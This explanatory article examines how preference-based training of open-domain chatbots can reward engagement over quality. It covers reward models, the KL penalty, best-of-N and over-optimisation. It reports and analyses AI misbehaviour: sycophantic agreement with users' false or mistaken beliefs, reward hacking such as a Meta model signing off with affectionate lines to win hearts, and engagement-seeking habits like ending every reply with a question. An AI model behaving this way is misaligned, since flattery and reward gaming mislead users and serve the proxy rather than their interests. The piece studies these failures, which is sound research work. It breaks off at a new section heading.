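# Training open-domain chatbots on human preferences, and the risk of rewarding engagement over quality

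## Open-domain dialogue, preference-based rewards, and the difference between engagement and quality

An open-domain chatbot converses on any subject its user raises and has no fixed task to complete. Examples include ChatGPT, in much of its use, and the companion characters on apps such as Chai. Task-oriented dialogue systems are built for specific tasks, such as booking a flight or resetting a password.

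Today's widely used chatbots are large language models, neural networks that developers first train to predict the next piece of a text and then train further on evidence of what people prefer. Some of that evidence comes from paid raters who compare replies. The rest comes from what users write next, how long they stay, whether they return, and which messages they mark with a thumb or a heart. Training on these signals has made chatbots more useful and more pleasant to talk to, but it can also teach them habits that win approval or attention without benefiting the user. The central question is when a rise in the measured signal no longer means better conversation.

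### Why open-domain chat has no built-in measure of success

A flight-booking system can be tested by checking whether the user ends up with the right ticket. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers understand how to evaluate such systems fairly well because they can program a check of task completion. Casual conversation has no similar test. *Predictive Engagement* (2019) attributes this difficulty to users of open-domain systems not pursuing a specific goal.

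Developers also cannot simply compare a reply with a reference answer, because most messages have many good answers. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) gives the example of a conversation about a break-in. "When was the break-in?" is a sensible reply, and so are "Was anything stolen?" and "Is anyone hurt". If the first is the reference answer, a score that counts shared words penalises the other two. The same score can favour "I don't know", which is made of common words. See and colleagues note that word-overlap scores for dialogue have little to no correlation with human judgement.

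Developers learn their measure of success from human feedback because they lack a better source. However, the *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) warns that human evaluations of dialogue can be inconsistent and hard to reproduce, partly because judgements are subjective and partly because instructions to raters are ambiguous.

### The training pipeline

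Suppose a user writes that a friend has not answered any messages for two weeks, and asks whether to write again.

A pretrained model has learned to predict internet text, so it might continue this message with more of the same story or with another person's question. Fine-tuning on example texts teaches it to reply, and the choice of texts affects how it replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research fine-tuned its chatbot on novels because ordinary conversational data had produced bland responses. Fine-tuning produces a policy, which is the chatbot viewed as a probability distribution over replies, given the conversation so far. For the question about the friend, the policy might give some probability to a question ("Did something happen between you?"), some to advice ("Send one short, friendly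 message and then leave it"), and some to validation ("You deserve better friends than that").

Developers then collect feedback. In the classic version, a rater reads two of these replies and picks the better one. Training needs scores for far more replies than people could read, so the developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score that stands in for human approval. Lambert (2025) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early and influential case, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the optimisation that followed.

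There are two common ways to use the score. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a reply, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, over many rounds. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged. The system generates N replies, scores them, and shows the user the highest-scoring one. Chai Research used best-of-N on its live app, with N set to four in some tests. If the reward model scores "You deserve better friends than that" above the other replies, the user will see it whenever it is one of the four.

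Reinforcement learning usually works towards an objective with two terms:

maximise E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_base(·|x) )

Here x is the conversation so far, y a reply, r the reward model's score and π the policy in training. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's replies. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy departs from the base model, π_base, the policy before reward optimisation began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the replies the new policy writes, of log π(y|x) minus log π_base(y|x). It is zero when the two policies are identical, and large when the new policy often writes replies that the base model would almost never write. The number β controls how strongly departures from the base model are penalised.

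Lambert derives the exact solution to this problem, a policy that gives each reply its base-model probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller β makes the same difference in reward shift the probabilities more. Suppose the base model asks the friend question three times as often as it offers the validating reply, and the reward model scores validation one point higher. With β at 1, the question remains slightly more common. With β at 0.5, validation becomes about two and a half times as common as the question, and with β at 0.1, more than 7,000 times as common.

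Developers include the penalty because the reward model is fallible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains that a policy that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses in the reward model without any real improvement. The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Reward hacking means raising the score in ways that do not serve that goal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case from Meta, where a model trained to earn heart reactions began, under strong optimisation, to close its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Lambert calls the general pattern over-optimisation, in which raising the proxy first improves the true objective and then damages it. Researchers plot this rise and fall against the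 KL divergence.

The KL penalty limits how far training on a bad reward moves the policy, but it doesn't correct the reward. The standard set-up also treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode, which is a limitation for conversation. Later outcomes, such as whether the friend ever wrote back, affect the reward only if the feedback used to train the reward model included them.

Commercial developers rarely rely on one score. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines reward signals such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

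### Where the feedback comes from

Everything the reward model can learn depends on who gave the feedback and what that person knew at the time.

| Source | Who gives it | When | What they can know at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of replies | Usually a paid rater, sometimes a user who sees two replies | On reading the replies | How each reply reads, and any facts they take the time to check |
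| Cues in the user's replies | The user, usually without meaning to rate anything | In the next message | Whether the chatbot understood the request, and how the reply felt |
| Length and return | The user, through behaviour that the company logs | At the end of the session, or hours to weeks later | Possibly how the advice worked out, but the log holds no reason for staying or returning |
| Hearts, thumbs and similar reactions | The few users who choose to react | Usually just after reading one message | How that message struck them |

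Raters have instructions and may have time to check claims that a user would take on trust, but they have no stake in the answer. The crowdworkers in See and colleagues' study chatted with a bot for six turns, under an assigned persona, and then answered questions about it. They could notice repetition or nonsense, but they didn't need the bot's advice on, say, writing to a friend who had gone silent. Han and colleagues object that expert annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of ordinary users. Lambert also notes that the chosen reply is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

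Users know what they meant, so their corrections, rephrased requests and thanks carry information that no outside rater can match. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports a close annotation of 109 real conversations, in which more than half of the user messages at later turns contained some feedback on the chatbot's replies. Attempts to improve a model with this feedback had mixed results, so plentiful feedback can still be poor training data.

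Conversation length and user return are attractive measures because every user supplies them. Irvine and colleagues define mean conversation length as the average number of user messages per session, and retention as the share of users who are active a set number of days after their first conversation. Companies compare versions of a chatbot on such measures in A/B tests, which are live experiments that assign users to versions at random. At Meta, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a classifier to predict whether a user will start a new session within six hours. They use it to pick promising candidates for A/B tests, not as a training reward, and they describe the label as an observed association, with no causal claim about any particular return. This caution is sensible, since a person may come back after three hours because the advice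 worked, because it failed, or because they have an unrelated question.

Reactions are easier to interpret because users give them deliberately, but they are too rare to be representative. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1 per cent of messages from Meta's assistant receive a heart. Hearts are concentrated in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often give them as a friendly way to end a conversation. The training data treats every message without a heart as a negative example, even if it solved the user's problem. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have a similar bias towards agreeable responses. OpenAI regards a thumbs-down as a useful sign that something went wrong, but a new reward based on these ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy that led the company to withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

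### Engagement, engagingness, quality and sycophancy

Engagement is observable use, such as the length of conversations, the number of messages, and return visits. Engagingness is a person's judgement that a conversation partner is interesting to talk to. Researchers' rating guides use "engaging" in both senses. *RADE* (2023) has raters judge whether a response is "engaging or interesting rather than rigid template", which is a judgement of engagingness. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) defines the same word as the ability to revive a conversation with messages that require responses. A chatbot could score well on that definition by ending every message with a question, even if the questions were dull.

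Raters also value qualities other than engagingness. See and colleagues varied how often a chatbot asked questions. Raters found it most engaging when about 66 per cent of its messages contained a question, but judged it the best listener at about 49 per cent. The best models in the study came close to human scores on engagingness but fell well short on humanness.

Quality is how well a reply serves the user on reflection, as opposed to how much they like it on first reading. A good reply is accurate, relevant, honest, safe and useful to the user's own ends. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that in matters such as relationships and hard decisions, what people want to hear often differs from what serves them best. The outcomes that would show whether a reply served the user, such as less regret or more accurate beliefs, appear days or weeks after the conversation,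 too late for single-session feedback to record. Because it can be paternalistic to decide what serves someone else, this definition leaves users to judge their own ends, with more time and information. It assumes that a person's considered view should outrank their impulse, a value judgement that most people make about themselves.

Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) excludes politeness, appropriate empathy and genuine agreement, and counts a shift towards the user's view at the cost of independent judgement. By that standard, a reply can be sycophantic without containing a false statement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that agreement and praise can occur separately, as when a chatbot flatters an argument it then rejects.

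We can't tell sycophancy from deserved agreement without knowing whether the user is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) requires ground truth about the user's claim to measure sycophancy. In the example, "that sounds painful" is kind, but "You deserve better friends than that" condemns a friend the chatbot knows only from two sentences, and who might be in hospital.

Three versions of that conversation show how much the definitions differ. In one, the chatbot suggests a single friendly message, the user sends it and closes the app, and the friend answers the next day. Quality is high and engagement is as low as it can be. Chai's simplest training label marks a reply as engaging only if the user writes again, so it would count this reply as a failure.

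In another conversation, the chatbot wrongly assumes that the user has been ignoring the friend, rather than the other way around, and recommends an apology. The user corrects it, and the chatbot says sorry but makes the same mistake two messages later. The conversation runs to a dozen messages before the user gives up. This raises the mean conversation length, and the same label marks every reply except the last as engaging, even though the chatbot was neither interesting nor useful. The user's corrections would reveal the failure, and so might a count of how often the user asked for a reply to be regenerated.

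A forty-message conversation may also be worth its full length. Suppose the chatbot asks how a friendship has been going and points out that the user cancelled the last three meetings. The user is annoyed, but thinks about it, calls the friend, and a month later is glad of the conversation. Engagement and quality are both high, but the user would probably not have marked the most valuable message with a heart. The logged engagement figures would have been the same if the chatbot had spent all forty messages commiserating.

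### When engagement is fair evidence of quality

Irvine and colleagues base their metrics on the assumption that users who find a chatbot's responses captivating will talk for longer and be more likely to return. This is reasonable for an entertainment chatbot, since its users come mostly for enjoyment. The model of media feeds in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) lets us state more exactly what the assumption requires.

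In their model a user has a considered self and an impulsive one. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability q. With probability p, impulse carries the user on to the next item whatever the considered self wants. Each wanted item is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. For anyone who uses the platform at all, the averages are:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

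net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If v = 2 and W = 1, a user with no impulsive streak (p = 0) who wants nine items on average stays for nine and gains 9. A user who wants five items (q = 0.8) but stays for another four on impulse (p = 0.8) also stays for nine, but gains only 1. A company that sees only session length cannot distinguish these users, and an A/B test that records only length does not help. If a change only makes the product more compulsive, sessions keep getting longer until the user's net benefit reaches zero, and then the user quits.

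The model concerns posts and videos, so it leaves out some causes of long chats, such as confusion. Its main condition still applies, though, and the length of a conversation is fair evidence of quality when people continue because they judge the next message worth their time. That is most plausible when people are talking for the sake of the conversation, or when the task is long and the user can see progress, as in drafting a letter. Length is also better evidence if corrections and requests for a new reply do not rise with it.

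Return visits are somewhat better evidence of quality, because the model assumes that users deliberate about whether to come at all. But a return shows only that the user expects to lose nothing by coming back, and the argument fails if users open the app out of habit or loneliness.

Engagement is poor evidence of quality when advice takes time to work, because users decide whether to continue before they know the outcome. The limited data on well-being also suggest that the number of messages is a poor measure of benefit. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) found that users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, reported better sleep and greater life satisfaction after four weeks, but the number of messages they sent did not predict any of the functioning outcomes. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), sustained heavy use was associated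 with slightly lower well-being later. Neither result shows that long conversations do harm, and the second is a small correlation.

Training on engagement further weakens the evidence that longer conversations mean more satisfied users. A link between the two in a company's past logs reflects the replies its past policy tended to write. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards replies that were rare in those logs, where the link may not hold. For example, ending every message with a question may lengthen conversations as much as giving good answers does.

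## Rewards learned from raters' comparisons, and how optimisation amplifies their biases

A rater who compares two replies supplies only a choice, and the reward model has to turn many such choices into scores.

### From choices to scores

Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a method of ranking from paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives every reply a score r and assumes that a rater's choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

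P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to win a comparison. A reply that scores one point higher than the other wins 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins 88 per cent.

Take the user whose friend has not answered for two weeks. Suppose the reward model currently gives 1.5 to "You deserve better friends than that" and 0.5 to "Did something happen between you?". It therefore predicts that 73 per cent of raters will choose the validating reply. Training compares this prediction with what a rater did, using the loss

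loss = −log P(chosen reply beats rejected reply)

If the rater chose validation, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose the question, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Each comparison raises the chosen reply's score relative to the other's by one minus the model's predicted probability of that choice, so choosing validation moves the scores by 0.27 units and choosing the question moves them by 0.73. When 73 raters in 100 choose validation, these changes cancel out at a difference of one point, and the scores settle there. The fitted difference between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose one over the other.

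These scores measure how consistently raters prefer one reply to another, not how much the difference matters. A reply that 99 in 100 raters choose because it is slightly warmer scores 4.6 points higher than the alternative, while one that 60 in 100 choose because it would keep them from a serious mistake scores only 0.4 points higher.

### The questions developers put to raters

The meaning of a score depends on the question raters answered, which has changed several times in open-domain dialogue. Judges in ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot competition, talked to a bot and answered "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale from 1 to 4. See and colleagues instead asked raters about eight aspects of conversation, including engagingness. Their bot matched the competition's winner, which had learned from much more data, when they controlled how often it repeated itself, how specific its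 words were and how often it asked questions. Raters' judgments of engagingness thus responded strongly to a few surface habits.

Scores on a scale are hard to compare between raters, because one rater's 3 may be another's 2. Comparing two single replies avoids this problem but can't reveal a bot that says the same thing every third turn. *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) applied comparison to whole conversations. Raters read two and chose which of two speakers, one from each, was more engaging, human, interesting or knowledgeable. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), the paper on Facebook's BlenderBot, used this method with the question "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" *ACUTE-EVAL* had tuned the wording to maximise agreement between raters. Agreement makes an evaluation cheaper and easier to repeat, but it doesn't show that the question measures what people gain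 from a conversation, and these raters were only imagining the long conversation they were asked about.

The evaluation of Google's Meena, also from 2020, went back to single replies. Raters marked whether each reply made sense in context and whether it was specific to that context. The second label was necessary because "I don't know" makes sense almost anywhere. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) treats this as a hybrid method, since raters give yes-or-no labels to individual utterances within a longer conversation. Two years later, the evaluation of Google's LaMDA added interestingness to these two qualities, and raters also judged safety and groundedness. A reply is grounded if reliable sources support its claims about the world, so raters have to look outside the conversation to check.

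Anthropic's comparisons from 2022 (Bai and colleagues) used broader terms. For helpfulness, crowdworkers chose the reply they would have found more helpful if they had written the request themselves. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad replies and marked the worse of two. The wording mattered more because these comparisons were training data from the start. A question that ranks finished chatbots well enough can still produce a poor reward, because training optimises for whatever raters will choose. Whether raters are asked for the more helpful reply or the more engaging one, they have to notice for themselves when a user is wrong.

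### How optimisation changes the mix of replies

The previous section gave the objective of reinforcement learning, expected reward minus β times the KL penalty, and stated its solution. The derivation is short, and it shows how a bias in the scores spreads. For a fixed conversation, write π₀(y) for the base model's probability of reply y, and λ = 1/β for the strength of optimisation. Consider the policy

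π_λ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λ r(y)) / Z(λ)

where Z(λ) is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(λ r(y)) over all replies, so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = (1/λ) · [ log( π_λ(y) / π₀(y) ) + log Z(λ) ]

Substituting this for the reward in the objective makes the base model's terms cancel. For any policy π,

E_π[r] − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π₀) = (1/λ) · log Z(λ) − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π_λ)

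The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second subtracts a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_λ. The best policy is therefore π_λ, which researchers call the tilted policy. Training only approximates it, because a neural network cannot adjust the probability of each reply separately.

The next step is to see what happens as λ grows. The derivative of log Z(λ) is the current policy's expected reward, E_λ[r]. The probability of a reply therefore changes at the rate π_λ(y) · (r(y) − E_λ[r]), so replies that score above the current average become more common and the others rarer. Now let q(y) be the quality of a reply. Multiplying by q(y) and adding up over all replies gives

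d/dλ E_λ[q] = E_λ[q r] − E_λ[q] · E_λ[r] = Cov_λ(q, r)

As optimisation increases, expected quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance of quality and reward among the replies that the current policy writes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this for any bounded property of a reply, such as whether it agrees with the user. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If the property is the reward itself, the covariance is the variance of the reward, which is never negative. More optimisation therefore never lowers expected reward, but it lowers expected quality when quality and reward have a negative covariance.

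A small example shows how optimising for reward can raise quality and then lower it. A chatbot gives three kinds of reply. Poor replies have reward 0 and quality 0, good ones have reward 1 and quality 1, and flattering ones have reward 2 and quality 0. The base model writes them with probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05.

| λ | Poor | Good | Flattering | Expected reward | Expected quality | Covariance of quality and reward |
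|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 1.36 | 0.44 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 1.70 | 0.25 | −0.18 |

At first, training mostly replaces poor replies with good ones, because flattery is too rare to matter much. Once poor replies are scarce, it mostly replaces good replies with flattering ones. The covariance here equals the share of good replies times (1 − expected reward), so quality peaks when expected reward reaches 1. This happens at λ ≈ 1.24, when half the replies are good. By λ = 2.5, the trained chatbot is worse than the base model, even though its expected reward has kept rising.

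Developers would not have found the problem by checking the base model's replies. Reward and quality have a correlation of 0.68 among those replies, which looks respectable for a reward model. The scores are wrong for only one reply in twenty, but optimisation makes those replies more common faster than any others.

Best-of-N follows the same pattern. The user sees a good reply if at least one of the N candidates is good and none is flattering, which has probability 0.95^N − 0.60^N. This probability rises to 0.70 at N = 5, then falls to 0.44 at N = 16 and 0.19 at N = 32. Shapira and colleagues give the general version, in which the relevant covariance is between the property and a power of the reply's rank by reward.

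### Raters' taste for agreement and length

Researchers looking for such an error in real comparisons have mostly studied whether raters favour replies that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and had GPT-4 describe how each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether a reply matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. It was right on 71.3 per cent of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

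Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the first. Raters also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but optimisation multiplies score differences. A preference of 56 to 44 is a score difference of 0.24, and at λ = 10 the tilted policy multiplies the odds of agreement by 11. A base model that agreed in one reply out of ten would then agree in more than half, if the replies were otherwise equal.

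Sharma and colleagues also used 266 common misconceptions to test whether truthful replies score higher than replies that agree with a user's mistake. They wrote plain corrections, and generated both fuller corrections with explanations and persuasive replies that endorsed the misconception. The reward model behind Claude 2, an assistant Anthropic released in 2023, scored the persuasive endorsement above the plain correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the fuller correction above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers also usually chose the fuller correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

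Each endorsement in this test was the best of 4,096 attempts, which made it unusually convincing, and the crowdworkers could not look anything up. Both conditions made them more likely than everyday raters to choose a falsehood. But the crowdworkers did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, and a user who does would probably find the endorsement more attractive.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* separates deserved from undeserved agreement, which the 2023 analysis did not. The study, mostly by researchers at Meta, used a language model to grade 41,783 examples from three collections of human choices. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, raters chose the more agreeable reply in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models,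 and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three collections.

Much of this preference was justified. When users made valid factual claims, raters favoured the more agreeable reply by about 14 points in both the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data. Agreement is more worrying when users make mistaken claims about morals or relationships. In those cases, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points and Anthropic's crowdworkers by 3.4, while Community Alignment raters disfavoured it by 2.3. The preference was also stronger when users signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement.

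This is good evidence that people don't always reward flattery, but it is less reassuring about the models that learn from such data. If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model can predict raters' choices well by learning to favour agreement, without learning to check the user's claim. It would then give high scores to responses that agree with users who are wrong. The Meta study mentions this possibility but did not test it by training a reward model on the comparisons.

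Comparisons may also reward length. A longer reply often holds more useful material, so it may deserve to win, but a model can then learn that length is valuable in itself. This would be a nuisance in conversation, where someone who asks whether to text a friend may want only two sentences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists verbosity beside sycophantic agreement among the strategies that make the proxy reward diverge from the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Smaller models, and models with less freedom to depart from the base model, relied more heavily on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not relieve over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length is evidently not the whole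 problem. These results do not show how much raters like length for its own sake, because they describe what models learned from the comparisons.

### From biased choices to a sycophantic chatbot

Shapira and colleagues work out when a bias in raters' choices makes the trained chatbot more sycophantic. They consider messages in which the user expresses a false belief, and sort the possible replies into those that endorse it and those that don't. Let p be the base model's probability of endorsing the belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(λr) over endorsing replies, and m₀ the same average over the others. Optimisation then changes the probability of endorsement by exactly

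p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(λ)

The sign depends on which group of replies has the higher exponential average, and the size depends on how evenly the base model's replies are split between the two groups. If the model almost never endorses a particular falsehood, p(1 − p) is close to zero, and mild optimisation changes little.

When λ is small, the sign depends only on which group has the higher average reward. To trace this difference to the raters, Shapira and colleagues pair each endorsing reply with each correcting one, take the log-odds that raters choose the endorsement, and average over all pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, this average equals the gap between the two groups' average rewards. The result assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted reward model, so the bias does not come from having too few comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the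 raters imperfectly, the gap still favours endorsement as long as the bias is large relative to the model's errors.

Raters can choose endorsement in most comparisons without producing a positive gap. Suppose nine in ten endorsing replies win 60 per cent of their comparisons against corrections, while the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1 per cent. Raters then choose endorsement 54 per cent of the time overall, but the average log-odds is slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09), so very weak optimisation makes endorsement rarer.

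Stronger optimisation reverses this. If all corrections score 0, then at λ = 1 the exponential average is 1.35 for endorsement and 1 for correction, so endorsement becomes more common than in the base model. Training has discarded the crude endorsements and kept the ones that raters liked. A developer who compared only average scores would have wrongly predicted that endorsement would become less common.

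Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in public reward models. They used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 sycophantic replies, which gave in to the user, and 64 that kept to the facts. The sycophantic replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When they applied best-of-N to replies from a separate chatbot, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the rest.

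So the gap predicts the direction of change, and in the same experiment the reward was higher for correction on most prompts. More optimisation against such a reward will make a chatbot more truthful on many questions and more sycophantic on others, and an average over all of them can hide the increase in sycophancy. The experiment covered questions with checkable answers, but raters can't check advice about a silent friend in the same way, so they have less reason to resist a sympathetic reply.

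It is less clear why raters would favour agreement. They may choose what feels supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when people judge replies to their own messages. The large margin for mistaken moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, is consistent with this, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to test it. The conjecture matters more for feedback from live users, who always judge answers to their own messages.

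Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports replacing human judgements with explicit rules or AI feedback, but the Meta study gives a reason for caution. In that study, researchers asked a language model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony told the grader to avoid contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

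The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against grading instructions that favoured 20 such values, and against paired instructions that favoured the opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test replies and the second in 36.9 per cent. The difference was 0.3 percentage points after ten steps and grew at every later check. They had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. An AI grader avoids the tastes of individual raters but can still inherit a bias from the person or model that writes its instructions.

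### How far optimisation can go before it does harm

Unlike in our worked example, researchers who study real reward models don't know the quality of every reply, and asking people to judge enough replies at every stage of training would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on the labels, optimised chatbots against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

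The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted the curves with simple formulas. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and a and b are constants for a given proxy, the gain in gold score is

best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The best-of-N curve peaks at a distance of d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more data both raised the achievable gold score, but training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely helped.

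The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 0.64 for four candidates, the number Chai Research used in some live tests, and about 6 for 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence to reach the same proxy score. The same KL divergence can therefore reflect different amounts of optimisation under the two methods, and a limit that is safe for one may not suit the other.

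Gao and colleagues also show that the fall in true reward matters because simple random error in the proxy would not cause it. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent error, both normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for errors that happened to raise the score. If the reward and the error had equal variance, only half of any apparent gain would be real, but the true reward would still rise. A fall requires other kinds of error, such as rare extreme errors or a systematic preference for the wrong replies. A liking for flattery that raters share can therefore reverse progress, while random disagreement among them would only slow it.

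Later work has found over-optimisation in other set-ups too. The 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms showed that these methods, which have no separate reward model, follow the same curve as reinforcement learning. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the pattern recurs across alignment methods and model sizes, and can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

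Results on the KL penalty are mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared the penalty with an alternative that rewards varied output without reference to the base model. Training with the KL penalty stayed stable, but the alternative led to severe over-optimisation in a 2.8-billion-parameter model, at divergences that had not done so in models of two other sizes.

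*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K, which caps how far the policy can depart from the base model. The limit grows with the square root of whichever is smaller, K or log M. Departing further helps only while the comparisons contain enough information to guide the policy, so the KL budget should grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Returns from more data diminish quickly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40 per cent.

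To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The best achievable gold score followed the predicted curve closely across proxy sizes, for both best-of-N and a simulated tilted policy, even when random noise flipped a third of the labels. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns.

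In this experiment, as in Gao and colleagues', the gold model defines what is good, and the proxy's only fault is that it imitates the gold model imperfectly. More comparisons reduce that fault, but they don't help when the raters favour the wrong reply, because a perfect imitation would reproduce their bias. A company that doubles its set of comparisons can therefore optimise a little harder without departing from what its raters prefer, and the extra optimisation will also strengthen any bias in those preferences.

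### Sycophancy that precedes preference training

However, chatbots may be sycophantic before any rater has compared their replies. When Sharma and colleagues tracked Claude 2 through reinforcement learning, they found sycophancy already present at the start, so pretraining and fine-tuning on example texts must have contributed. One plausible reason is that people who write to each other often share opinions, so a model that predicts text well will often predict agreement.

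Optimisation can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. When Sharma and colleagues applied best-of-N sampling with the Claude 2 reward model, the chatbot became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, it became more likely to repeat mistakes and to adjust its feedback on a piece of writing to match the user's apparent opinion of it.

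The objection is right that some sycophancy begins in earlier stages of training, and this is consistent with the theory. The tilted policy multiplies the base model's probabilities, so it can only amplify flattery that the base model already produces. If the base model in the worked example wrote flattering replies 0.5 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent, with poor replies making up the difference, the best achievable quality would rise from 0.50 to 0.76. Developers could also optimise about twice as hard before quality began to fall. Work on the earlier stages is therefore useful even if the raters' bias stays the same.

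Information in the prompt can also make a trained model more sycophantic. When the Meta study placed a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points across 14 trained models. All of them may already have been trained on preferences, so the result doesn't show whether that training caused the sycophancy or failed to remove it.

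A fairer test compares the same model before and after preference training. Shapira and colleagues did this with one publicly available pair and found that the version trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues add that a reward that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out of Claude 2, whatever its origin, but Claude 2 remained sycophantic.

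## Rewards computed from cues in the user's replies

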